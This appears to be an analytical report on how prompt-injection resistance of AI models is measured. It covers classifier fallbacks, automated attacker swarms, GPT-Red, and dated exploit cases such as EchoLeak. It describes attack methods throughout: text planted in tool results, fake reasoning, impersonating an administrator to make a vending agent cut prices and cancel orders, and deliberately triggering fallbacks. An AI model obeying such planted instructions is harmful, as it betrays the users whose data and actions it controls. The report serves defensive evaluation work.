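Opus 5's attack success rate in coding was almost five times its July figure, and attackers succeeded in twice as many scenarios. The model had not changed, but Anthropic had begun testing with the classifiers that guard against misuse in hacking and biology. When one of these classifiers blocks a request, an earlier model can answer instead, and for hacking that model is Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the coding-test requests that were sent to Opus 5 and received a valid response. It answered none of those sent to Sonnet 5, whose coding figures stayed the same.

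The effect was largest for Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5. In July, Mythos 5 had an attack success rate of 0.45% in coding. In September, Fable 5's rate was 9.70% because Opus 4.8 served 99% of its requests, so that figure in practice measures Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 also answered 95% of the coding requests sent to Fable 5.1. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but this is weak evidence of an improvement. At Opus 5's July attack success rate of 0.56%, 369 attempts would produce about two successes on average, and none about one time in eight. The hacking classifier had also let these 369 requests through, so they may have contained milder attacks.

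In the browser test, most of Fable 5.1's 29 failures came from the fallback models, according to a rough split based on Anthropic's figures. Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of the 1,100 attempts and failed in 20, an ASR of about 17%. Opus 5 took over in 5% and failed in one. Fable 5.1 handled the rest and failed in eight, or about 0.9%.

The classifier keeps a powerful model from helping with hacking by passing the work to a model that attackers can hijack more easily, so a safeguard against one danger made another worse. If planted text can set off the classifier, an attacker could deliberately trigger the switch to the more vulnerable model. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. Results that include the fallback are the right ones for judging how well users are protected, while results without it are better for judging whether Anthropic's training is working. A series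 that switches between the two kinds of results can't reliably track changes in either protection or training.

The September card contains other breaks. Gray Swan had discovered that its "without thinking" runs for the Claude 5 models had used a form of thinking because the default setting had changed. In July, Opus 5 had appeared about equally robust with thinking on or off. Its corrected computer-use ASR is 0.18% with thinking (5 of 2,800 attempts) and 3.57% without (100 of 2,800). A developer who turned thinking off to save money after reading the July card would have taken on a risk that the card didn't show. Thinking doesn't always lower the ASR, however. Opus 4.8, which the error did not affect, had a browser ASR of 31.5% with thinking and 17.8% without.

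Anthropic also cut the browser test from 129 environments to 110, and the ASR fell for both models that appear under the same name in both cards. The ASR of the model underlying Mythos 5 and Fable 5 fell from 29.7% to 6.04%, even though the fallback to Opus 4.8 should have made its result worse, so the new selection was apparently much easier. Anthropic called this an adaptive evaluation in July, but in September it explained that the attacks came from testing Opus 4.7 and that it had then applied them to newer models, which makes this a transfer test. On Gray Swan's outside benchmark, Opus 5's ASR within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8% after the benchmark grew by nine scenarios and Anthropic allowed fallbacks.

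### A stronger attacker on the same scenarios

Gray Swan had meanwhile built a new version of Shade for coding, trained for longer on a wider variety of attacks. The 40 scenarios and the limit of 200 attempts stayed the same. The September card also has results for this attacker, again with thinking on.

| Model | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 15.76% (35 of 40) |
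| Opus 5 | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% (40 of 40) | 34.09% (39 of 40) |
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |

In July, 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. With the new attacker, nine out of ten did, including at least one in every scenario. Fallbacks contributed to this, but Anthropic confirms that attacks also succeeded against Opus 5 itself. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 had looked about equally strong in July, when Sonnet 5's attack success rate was 0.31%, but with the new attacker Opus 5's rate was more than four times Sonnet 5's.

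These results cast doubt on the twelvefold improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. The September table has no row for Opus 4.8, but its ASR can be estimated from the Fable 5.1 figures. Opus 4.8 served about 64% of the requests in that test, and all the successful attacks came through it. The overall ASR of 56.87% therefore implies that roughly 90% of the attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded, about the same as for Opus 5. The estimate is rough because the classifier decided which requests Opus 4.8 received, but it suggests that much of Opus 5's advantage in July was specific to one attacker, which was trained on older models.

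By contrast, none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That is far more evidence than the 369 requests in the weaker test, but the hacking classifier had again removed the other requests. If those were the most dangerous ones, Fable 5.1 might do worse without the classifier.

Anthropic regards the new attacker as a stress test with a "highly permissive threat model" and doesn't expect real attackers to succeed as often. That is a reasonable view of the absolute success rates, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the scenarios used in the test. It is a weaker defense of the trend across releases, because the old attacker had also trained on those scenarios, and its low success rates were the evidence for progress in July. Anthropic plans to use the stronger attacker as its main coding test from now on, which will restart the series with much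 higher attack success rates.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a way to avoid such breaks, in which Google DeepMind continuously runs a set of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. This shows whether a higher ASR comes from better attackers, who raise every model's ASR, or from a new weakness, which raises only the latest model's, as repeating an older model in each live competition does. Anthropic partly follows this approach by testing several recent models for each card, but it drops the oldest ones. Testing Opus 4.8 directly with the new Shade would replace the rough estimate of 90% with a measurement.

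Each company chooses its own test scenarios, so comparisons with other developers depend mostly on outside tests. In September, the best model from another developer on Gray Swan's benchmark was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, compared with 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's lead was measured on replayed attacks, and the coding results show how much such a lead can shrink when the attacker improves.

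### Auto mode and the meaning of zero

In July, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on in any of the 129 browser environments. The Decoder concluded that the model "may have solved" browser-based prompt injection and contrasted this with OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved.

This result is due mostly to auto mode rather than to Opus 5. Auto mode also reduced the number of environments in which attackers could hijack the model from 71 to zero for Mythos 5, and from 81 to one for Opus 4.8. With auto mode on, a model that attackers could otherwise hijack in more than half of the environments did as well as one that they could otherwise hijack in 11. The test is therefore saturated when auto mode is on and no longer distinguishes between the models.

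Zero breaks also leave room for a rate above zero. Suppose the 129 environments were a random sample of everything an agent might meet, and that attackers could break a share *q* of all such environments. The chance of seeing no breaks in the sample would be

(1 − *q*)^129

This equals 5% when *q* is about 2.3%. A higher true rate would have produced at least one break more than 95% of the time, so 2.3% is the highest rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence. At that rate, if a million agents each met one such attack, about 23,000 of the attacks would succeed. To lower the limit to 0.1%, Anthropic would need about 3,000 environments with no breaks.

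The ten attempts in one environment share the same page, task and goal, so a second attempt provides much less new information than a new environment would. Using the 1,290 attempts as the sample, which would give a limit of 0.23%, would therefore be a mistake.

Anthropic also chose the environments rather than sampling them at random, which matters more than the arithmetic. Its description of the September test implies that nobody revised an attack after auto mode had blocked it. The filter that Chen and colleagues trained blocked nearly all the original injections but did much worse against an adaptive attacker. Auto mode has an additional layer and may hold up much better. A test in which the attacker studies auto mode and adapts to it would show whether it does.

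Anthropic's main argument for auto mode is that an attack has to get past two layers that work at different points. If each layer independently missed 10% of attacks, only 1% would get through. More would get through if the layers tended to miss the same attacks, which could happen even though they work at different points. For example, the probes may miss a message that looks like an ordinary business request, and the classifier may then miss the action it asks for because that looks ordinary too.

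The coding results show a similar dependence between the probes and the models. Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut Opus 5's ASR by 80% but Sonnet 5's by only 19%. Most of the attacks that succeeded against Sonnet 5 also got past the probes. Multiplying Sonnet 5's ASR without probes by the probes' 20% failure rate with Opus 5 would therefore have underestimated its ASR with probes by a factor of about four.

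The probes helped even less in computer use. In July, they cut Opus 4.8's attack success rate from 7.14% to 5.11%. In September, they made no difference for Fable 5.1, where only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded even without them.

In September, auto mode again had no failures with Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. It failed once with Fable 5, after the session had fallen back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked the successful browser attacks by hand and judged all of them to be in low-severity scenarios. The browser tables don't cover people who use Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic runs this test, without auto mode. Cowork always has the probes on, so these users' risk lies between the two published columns. For Opus 5 in July, that range is 0 to 11 broken environments out of 129.

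One reader was less hopeful about Opus 5 than The Decoder, and objected that people will always find new vulnerabilities and exploit them. The reader was commenting on *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security. The stronger Shade that appeared a few weeks later supports this objection for the bare model. It is weaker evidence about auto mode, because Gray Swan's new attacker was for coding and Anthropic tested it only against the probes.

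### A weakness outside the injection tests

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model makes the slightly more cautious claim that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card.

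In the same summary, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than the earlier models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own prompts. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of an employee who pastes in an email and asks for a summary. If the email tells the model to ignore that request and praise a job applicant, the model may obey. Digital Matters, which read the card through a text extraction tool, found no figure for the size of the change.

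Both statements can be true because of how Anthropic defines its tests. The Opus 5 card defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results. That excludes text a user pastes in, which is part of the user's message, even though the attacker's aim and the user's loss may be the same. A series limited to tool results would show steady progress from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 while attacks through pasted text became more dangerous.

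Digital Matters explains that pasted text is also harder to defend against. The software labels a fetched web page as a tool result, which shows the model that the text didn't come from the user. A pasted email carries the user's label, so the model has to work out from the wording alone where the request ends and the email begins. Training a model to trust labels more might make this worse, because it would then give pasted text the full authority of the user. It is unknown whether this happened with Opus 5.5.

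The regression matters because people paste text so often, and doing so requires no connected accounts. The damage still depends on the agent's permissions. A successful attack in a plain chat window can distort a summary or a draft, while the same pasted paragraph might cause an agent with access to the user's email to send a message. Until a test covers pasted text, staff who handle messages from strangers are safer passing them to the agent as files or through a connector, which at least labels them as outside material.

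In October, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* on this improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for quick and repetitive work. If companies use cheap models for the most tasks, gains in those models may reduce total harm more than gains in the best ones.

Claude Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, likewise describes the safeguards as the only difference. An injection score for Fable 5.2 can therefore describe the new model, an older one that answers in its place, or a mixture, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Comparing that score with Fable 5.1's requires knowing what share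 of the requests each model answered and which version of Shade carried out the attack.

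## Experiments in which the attacker also improves

When Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade, its attacks on Claude Opus 5 in coding tests went from rarely working to succeeding nine times out of ten. Real attackers improve too, partly because they can use newer AI models to write their attacks. A test that keeps the same attacker from year to year therefore overstates progress, even if that attacker revises its texts in response to each defense, because it becomes more outdated with each new model release. To find out whether defenses are keeping pace, researchers have to vary both the attacker and the defense.

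### A swarm of attacking agents

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran such an experiment in November 2026. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent uses simulated tools for a user's task and also has access to tools from an unrelated field. In one scenario, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the agent enter blood pressure readings in a health tracker. The attacker plants text in the result of the last tool call that the user's task requires. An attack succeeds only if the agent calls the attacker's chosen tool in its next turn, with almost exactly the right settings.

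The target actions can be harmless. A model may refuse to empty a bank account because it recognizes theft, even if it can't tell the attacker's words from the user's. Knowledge of security doesn't help the model when the target is harmless. Harmless steps can also add up to an attack, as when ransomware lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals. Models probably follow harmless planted instructions more readily than harmful ones, so results from harmless targets are better for comparing models than for estimating losses.

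The attacker was a swarm of 16 agents in eight pairs. Each agent wrote a text, learned how close it came to working, and revised it. The agents shared notes and could see the best results so far. Each pair started with a strategy from a fixed collection that the researchers had built in earlier runs against an older Gemini model. Each agent could test 20 texts, for a total of up to 320 queries per scenario, and the search stopped at the first success. The swarm couldn't see the defending model's reasoning in the main tests. The researchers switched off Google's safety classifiers and its injection defenses outside the model, so the results describe the Gemini models alone and not Google's products.

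The table gives the attack resistance rate (ARR), the share of scenarios in which no attempt succeeded. Each column is for a different Gemini model powering the swarm.

| Defending model | 3.6 Flash, 150 queries | 3.7 Flash, 150 queries | 3.8 Flash, 150 queries | 4 Argon, 150 queries | 4 Argon, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
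| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 7% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

With 100 scenarios, chance alone can produce differences of up to about ten percentage points.

### How the choice of attacker changes the trend

These results contain several different histories of Gemini's progress.

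| Attacker | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3.6 Flash, 150 queries | 17% | 79% | 76% | 100% |
| Same model as the defender, 150 queries | 17% | 82% | 73% | 87% |
| Always 4 Argon, 320 queries | 1% | 6% | 10% | 66% |

When 3.6 Flash is always the attacker, the results show how much better each model resists an unchanging opponent. Argon resisted in every scenario, so by this measure the defensive work looks finished. A developer that never updates its automated attacker would see a similar trend.

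Having each model attack itself comes closest to testing whether defenses keep pace, because the attacker improves along with the defender. Resistance still rose from 17% to 87%, so Gemini's resistance improved faster than its skill at attacking over the whole period. But nearly all of that gain came with 3.7 Flash. From 3.7 Flash to Argon, the share of scenarios that the attacker broke fell only from 18% to 13%, which could be chance. Over the same releases, the share that the 3.6 Flash attacker broke fell from 21% to zero.

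Using Argon to attack every model at the full budget shows how well each would resist the best attacker in the study, which a company still running an older model needs to know. The main improvement also comes at a different release than it does with the weak attacker. The move from 3.6 to 3.7 Flash raised resistance by 62 points against the weak attacker but by only five against Argon. The move from 3.8 Flash to Argon raised it by 24 points against the weak attacker, the largest gain still possible, and by 56 points against Argon. That last move combines a new release with a change of model line, because Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper models and Argon isn't part of it.

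A released model also becomes easier to attack as attackers get better models. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attacks in 73% of scenarios when it attacked itself, but in 34% when Argon attacked it with the same number of queries. Attackers also succeed more often when they can make more queries, even against Argon, the best defender. When Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 within 320, so it would probably have succeeded in more with a larger query budget.

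None of the three open-weight models, which anyone can download, resisted in more than 9% of scenarios, even against 3.6 Flash. These models do well on ordinary capability tests, so general ability doesn't by itself bring resistance to injection. People can run them without any company's filters, and a test of the model alone then measures the protection those users actually have.

### Attackers that learn from earlier attacks

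In a separate test against 3.8 Flash, Kurakin and colleagues let the swarm start with no strategies and save new ones as it succeeded. When Argon powered the swarm, 3.8 Flash resisted in only 5% of scenarios within 150 queries, compared with 34% when the strategies stayed frozen. When 3.8 Flash powered a swarm that had no strategies and couldn't save any, the target resisted in 91%. The scenarios and query limit were the same each time, so how secure 3.8 Flash looks depends heavily on the attacker. The researchers didn't run the learning swarm against Argon, whose 66% resistance rate might also fall.

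One attacker can also pass its experience to another. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PIMiner, an attacker that records its strategies in text files, with notes on when each one works and fails. It built this library by attacking two GPT-5 models and two Claude 4.5 models, then used it on models it had never attacked. The test used 21 scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, with ten attempts at each. PIMiner succeeded in 16 of the scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13 on GPT-5.1, but only one on Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers gave the library to a simpler attacker built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of scenarios in which that attacker succeeded against GPT-4o-mini rose from 14% to 52%.

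Building the library took about $20 in queries to the target models, plus the Claude Code subscription that powered the attacker. Wang and colleagues estimate that attackers trained by reinforcement learning can need 10,000 queries, which would cost over $100 for a target such as GPT-5. They have published PIMiner's code.

### Training an attacker and a defender against each other

OpenAI has used an improving attacker to train its defenses. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that started as GPT-5.5 and learned to attack other models that were learning to resist it. In each round, the attacker receives a harmful goal and a place to plant text, such as an email or a file. It tries out texts on a defender and submits one. It earns a reward if the attack works and changes only what a real attacker could edit, while the defender earns a reward for resisting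 and completing the user's task. As defenders learn to stop one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this as for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models.

In a smaller controlled run, Wallace and colleagues saved versions of the attacker and the defender at several stages and tested them against each other. Later attackers were better than earlier ones at breaking nearly every version of the defender. This suggests that the attackers had gained general skill and hadn't just learned the weaknesses of their latest opponent.

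An early version of GPT-Red learned to write planted text that resembles the target model's own reasoning. The target then treats the text as its own conclusion and acts on it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell independently found the same weakness in their work on role confusion.

GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practiced on a simulation, then posed as an administrator and got the live agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50. It also got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 for sale at $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. Practice on a close copy was enough in this case, although Anthropic argues that real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up. OpenAI supplied the copy, which an outsider would have had to build.

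OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The 13% is probably an average over human attacks, not the share of scenarios that at least one person broke, because participants in the competition broke even the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, in 35% of scenarios. Wallace and colleagues also describe their measure as an average attack success rate.

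GPT-Red's lead also comes partly from its access to the target. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human figure with a single attack, and did better when it could test its attack texts on the defender. PIMiner reached 61.9% against GPT-5.1 on about half of the same scenarios, which suggests that much cheaper attackers can achieve a large part of what GPT-Red does. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

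OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of the attacks that imitate a model's reasoning, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. In the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red acted as the user, its direct injections succeeded 0.05% of the time, according to OpenAI. On strong attacks and types of task that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of training, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. These lower figures are more informative because the model hadn't trained on the same material.

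GPT-Red had finished its own training before OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. The final test therefore used a fixed attacker whose methods GPT-5.6 had already been trained against. A successor trained against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test, and OpenAI plans to build stronger versions of GPT-Red.

Tests with human-written attacks give mixed evidence of the gain. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in the 2025 competition's dataset except one, which Wallace and colleagues attribute to a grading error. But in Anthropic's July test, which used attacks from a later competition, GPT-5.6 Sol did barely better than GPT-5.5.

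### Many successes from one trick

In early experiments with a single defender, OpenAI's attacker often settled on a narrow range of attacks. Wallace and colleagues got more variety by training the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses. The attack success rate (ASR) measures how often attacks succeed, so it doesn't measure how varied they are.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, used a catalog of 34 injection techniques to measure how much attackers repeat the same ones. They ran several attackers against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, with the same amount of compute for each main comparison. Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, broke 84.1% of scenarios, but over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. The researchers' own attacker, AutoPI, which works through the whole catalog, broke only 42.9% of scenarios, but its successes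 covered 31 of the 34 techniques, compared with 21 for Climbing the Hill. If a developer trained a model to distrust claims of authority, Climbing the Hill's success rate might collapse while many other techniques still worked.

AutoPI has an advantage on this measure because it searches the catalog the researchers used for scoring. When they compared equal numbers of successes, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average and PIMiner 20.4. Climbing the Hill covered 16.5, so the contrast between frequent and varied success remains.

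A test can overstate a model's resistance if its attacker neglects a technique. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which resisted 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. It resisted in only 36% when the attacker was restricted to making planted text look like a new turn in the conversation. The general attacker had therefore failed to exploit a serious weakness.

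Repetition matters even more when developers train models on the attacks they collect. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks with the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had seen. In the worst of the three tests, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%.

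That is 19 tasks against 11, out of 40. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose these 40 because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model. PISmith's collection also produced the weaker defense in two of the three other comparisons, which used another model or training method, but the differences there were only one or two tasks. The results are therefore weak evidence that more attacks made the defense worse, and stronger evidence that a much larger collection does not necessarily make it better.

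He and colleagues attribute the result at least partly to repetition. Both attackers receive rewards for variety, but those rewards depend on wording, so an attacker can earn them by rephrasing one trick. The researchers' own attacker earns an extra reward for a working attack that its earlier strategies can't explain. It collected 8,299 attacks, more than PISmith, and training on them in the same way cut the worst result to 20%. An attacker can therefore succeed often and also produce useful training data if its attacks vary enough.

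The researchers' full defense, which also changes how the model trains on these attacks, kept the scenario-level ASR at 10% or less against attackers with about 250 tries. But a model with only four billion parameters wrote those attacks. Given how much Gemini's resistance depended on the attacker, the defense may do considerably worse against attacks written by a frontier model.

Training that covers only some kinds of input can also make a model weaker on others. According to Damianakis and Psounis, an Anthropic system card describes how training Claude to recognize injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions in text that users paste. The same side effect may explain why Claude Opus 5.5 got worse at handling pasted text.

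### What a comparable series would need

A series of tests needs a frozen attacker as an anchor, with the same model, prompts, stored strategies and scenarios each time, so that any change in the results comes from the defenders. An anchor eventually becomes too weak to measure further improvement. The 3.6 Flash attacker, for example, can no longer break Argon in any scenario. Testers should introduce a new anchor before the old one reaches that point and run both on the same models for at least one release, so that readers can connect the old results with the new ones.

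The series also needs the best attacker available at the time of each test, and that attacker should be allowed to adapt as it goes. The attacker's results show how exposed each model is at that time. They may jump when the attacker improves, as the coding results did with the new Shade, but the anchor would show whether the defender had also changed.

Testers should state the attacker's budget in both queries and money. In Damianakis and Psounis's comparison, the same amount of computing, including any training beforehand, allowed 529 attempts per scenario by AutoPI, 41 by Climbing the Hill and 32 by PIMiner. A limit on attempts alone favors attackers that use more computing per attempt. Stating the cost in dollars would also let readers judge whether an attack is worth the money to an attacker.

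Finally, testers should publish the result for every pair of attacker and defender, as Kurakin and colleagues did. When each model attacked itself, resistance was 82% for 3.7 Flash and 87% for Argon. Those two figures alone don't show whether both sides had improved or neither had, but the other pairs show that both improved a great deal. The continuous tests in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* could supply results for every pair, provided Google also keeps its old attackers. Breaking down the successful attacks by technique would show whether the best attacker relied on only one.

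### Why strong attackers stay private

Outsiders can't run this series today because developers rarely release strong attackers. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that criminals can't use it. Some attackers are public, including Prompt Siren, a toolkit from Meta's research group, and Damianakis and Psounis ran the public code of three others, PIMiner, Climbing the Hill and AutoDojo. Kurakin and colleagues therefore overstate the shortage when they say that almost no adaptive attacks can be repeated on new models and that Prompt Siren is the only reproducible open-source one. But none of these public attackers has a published result against a model as resistant as Argon in the same scenarios, so nobody knows how far they fall short of the private ones.

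Releasing only outdated attackers would be safer but would still carry risk. The 3.6 Flash attacker is useless against Argon, yet it broke each of the three open-weight models in at least 91% of scenarios. Releasing it would put people who run agents on those models at risk.

A government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could instead keep the attackers private and run them on every developer's models, which would also allow comparisons between companies. Kurakin and colleagues tested Gemini and open-weight models, and OpenAI tested its own models, so neither study shows how Claude would do against the same attacker. Developers would have to trust the institute with their best attack tools and let it test their models with rivals' tools. Several already cooperate on Gray Swan's benchmark, though sharing an archive of attacks is a smaller step than sharing a system that writes new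 ones.

### Is prompt injection nearly solved?

The optimistic view rests on very low attack success rates for the best models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites Anthropic's test in which no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Replayed attacks from Gray Swan's competitions rarely work on recent Gemini models. Even against the cheap Claude Haiku 5.5, Damianakis and Psounis found that AutoPI broke only six of 97 scenarios with up to 601 attempts at each, while AgentDojo's fixed message broke four with one attempt at each. Their claim that AutoPI's attack success rate is 20% to 50% higher than its rivals' therefore reflects a difference of one or two scenarios. However, an open-weight Qwen model wrote AutoPI's attacks, and a stronger attacker might have broken more scenarios.

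Kurakin and colleagues conclude that prompt injection is "quite far from solved", since Argon succeeded in a third of scenarios even when attacking itself. OpenAI, which had earlier trained an automated attacker to test its browser agent, also expects to work on the problem "for years to come".

In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), Ariel Fogel, who works at the security firm Pillar Security and contributes to the security organization OWASP, argues that the flaw lies in the architecture. Like David C, he says that language models have no reliable boundary between instructions and data. Fogel adds that familiar controls can fail with agents. In some attacks, a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands the attacker needed. Fogel's argument about architecture doesn't depend on test scores, so a low ASR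 can't refute it, but it also doesn't show how often attacks will succeed.

Much of the disagreement comes from testing different things. Anthropic's result of zero came from testing a product with its safeguards on against attacks that nobody had revised to get past them. Argon was tested against a bare model, with harmless target actions and hundreds of queries. Kurakin and colleagues ran one small test with Google's defenses outside the model switched on, using GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios. A version of their swarm broke six scenarios within 25 queries, and Prompt Siren broke two. GLM-5.3 had broken the bare 3.6 Flash in about 89% of the synthetic scenarios within 150 queries. The defenses, the smaller query budget and the harmful goals could all have contributed to the drop, so the test doesn't show how much the defenses helped. A fair test of the optimistic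 view would let an attacker as strong as Argon adapt to a finished product's safeguards.

Most criminals probably don't have such an attacker yet. The researchers ran Argon without the safety classifiers that might stop a paying customer from using it to write attacks. Criminals can freely download open-weight models, but the swarm broke Argon in at most 3.3% of scenarios within 150 queries when it ran on those models. For the best closed models, "nearly solved" is therefore a fair description of attacks that use old texts or today's open-weight models. It is wrong for agents built on open-weight models, and it could become wrong for closed ones once an open-weight model can attack as well as Argon does. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on training models to resist attacks, and Fogel agrees. Fogel wants automatic monitoring that can stop a hijacked agent within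 minutes, and short-lived credentials that limit what the agent can do until then.

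## Case records: time from a new kind of exploit to its mitigation

A red-teaming score measures how well an agent resists attack on the day of the test, but not how long users stay exposed after someone finds an attack that works. The best evidence of that exposure time comes from dated records in which security researchers report what they found and when the vendor repaired it. Each record gives a value for the mitigation lag, the *L* in the queue model of open exploit classes. Few such records exist, and most come from firms that sell protection against these attacks.

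### Where the clock starts and stops

A lag runs between two dates, and a single case can offer several to choose from:

- the first demonstration that the attack works, in private or in public
- the private report to the vendor
- the repair of the single bug
- the mitigation of the whole exploit class, so that variants of the attack fail too
- the protection of most installations, which comes after the repair if customers have to install an update

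EchoLeak shows how much the choice of dates matters. This attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, let an outsider steal an employee's data by sending one email, as long as the employee kept using Copilot as usual. Aim Security built a working version in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date the full repair to May. Aim published its findings on June 11.

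| Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Private report, January 2025 | First attempted repair, April 2025 | 60–119 days |
| Private report, January 2025 | Full repair, May 2025 | 90–150 days |
| Publication, June 11, 2025 | Full repair, May 2025 | below zero |
| First full description of indirect prompt injection, 2023 | Mitigation of that class | more than three years, still running |

The lag is a range when only the month is known. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Goldman that the repair took five months, which suggests that it ended closer to June.

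The private report is a better starting point than publication, because criminals could have found the same weakness in the meantime. Aim held back its findings until the repair was complete, so counting from publication would put Microsoft's fix before the start of the count. Microsoft reported no sign that anyone had used EchoLeak against its customers, but customers can't always check such statements. *ShadowLeak*, a similar attack on ChatGPT's research agent, sent the stolen data from the provider's own servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the victim's browser and company monitoring might therefore record nothing.

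The end date, too, usually depends on the vendor's own claim that the exploit has been mitigated. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which uses EchoLeak as a case study, argues that investigators would need Copilot's documentation and change logs to judge whether Microsoft's patches were adequate.

### Seven cases and their lags

Each time in the table below runs from the private report of a bug to the repair of that individual bug, except for tool poisoning, which its discoverers announced publicly. The Gemini Trifecta is a group of three bugs in Google's Gemini assistant, each with its own dates.

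| Case | Product | Reported | Repaired | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email and link attack | Microsoft 365 Copilot | February 2024 | July 2024 | 123–181 |
| Trifecta: log summaries | Gemini Cloud Assist | December 19, 2024 | March 5, 2025 | 76 |
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | 90–150 |
| Tool poisoning | Model Context Protocol | April 1, 2025 | still open on June 30, 2026 | more than 455 |
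| Trifecta: search history | Gemini | April 4, 2025 | July 11–25, 2025 | 98–112 |
| Trifecta: browsing tool | Gemini | April 16, 2025 | June 18, 2025 | 63 |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | August 31, 2025 | January 13, 2026 | 135 |
| Copirate 365 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | October 16, 2025 | March 5, 2026 | 140 |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | December 2025 | August 18, 2026 | 230–260 |

The security firm Tenable named the Trifecta and described all three bugs in *The Trifecta* (2025). The first let an attacker write instructions into a cloud customer's logs by contacting one of the customer's public services. When the customer asked Gemini to explain the logs, the answer could contain a phishing link. Google fixed this by no longer making links in log summaries clickable. According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), Google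 confirmed the bug within two weeks, so most of the 76 days went into changing how the summaries display links.

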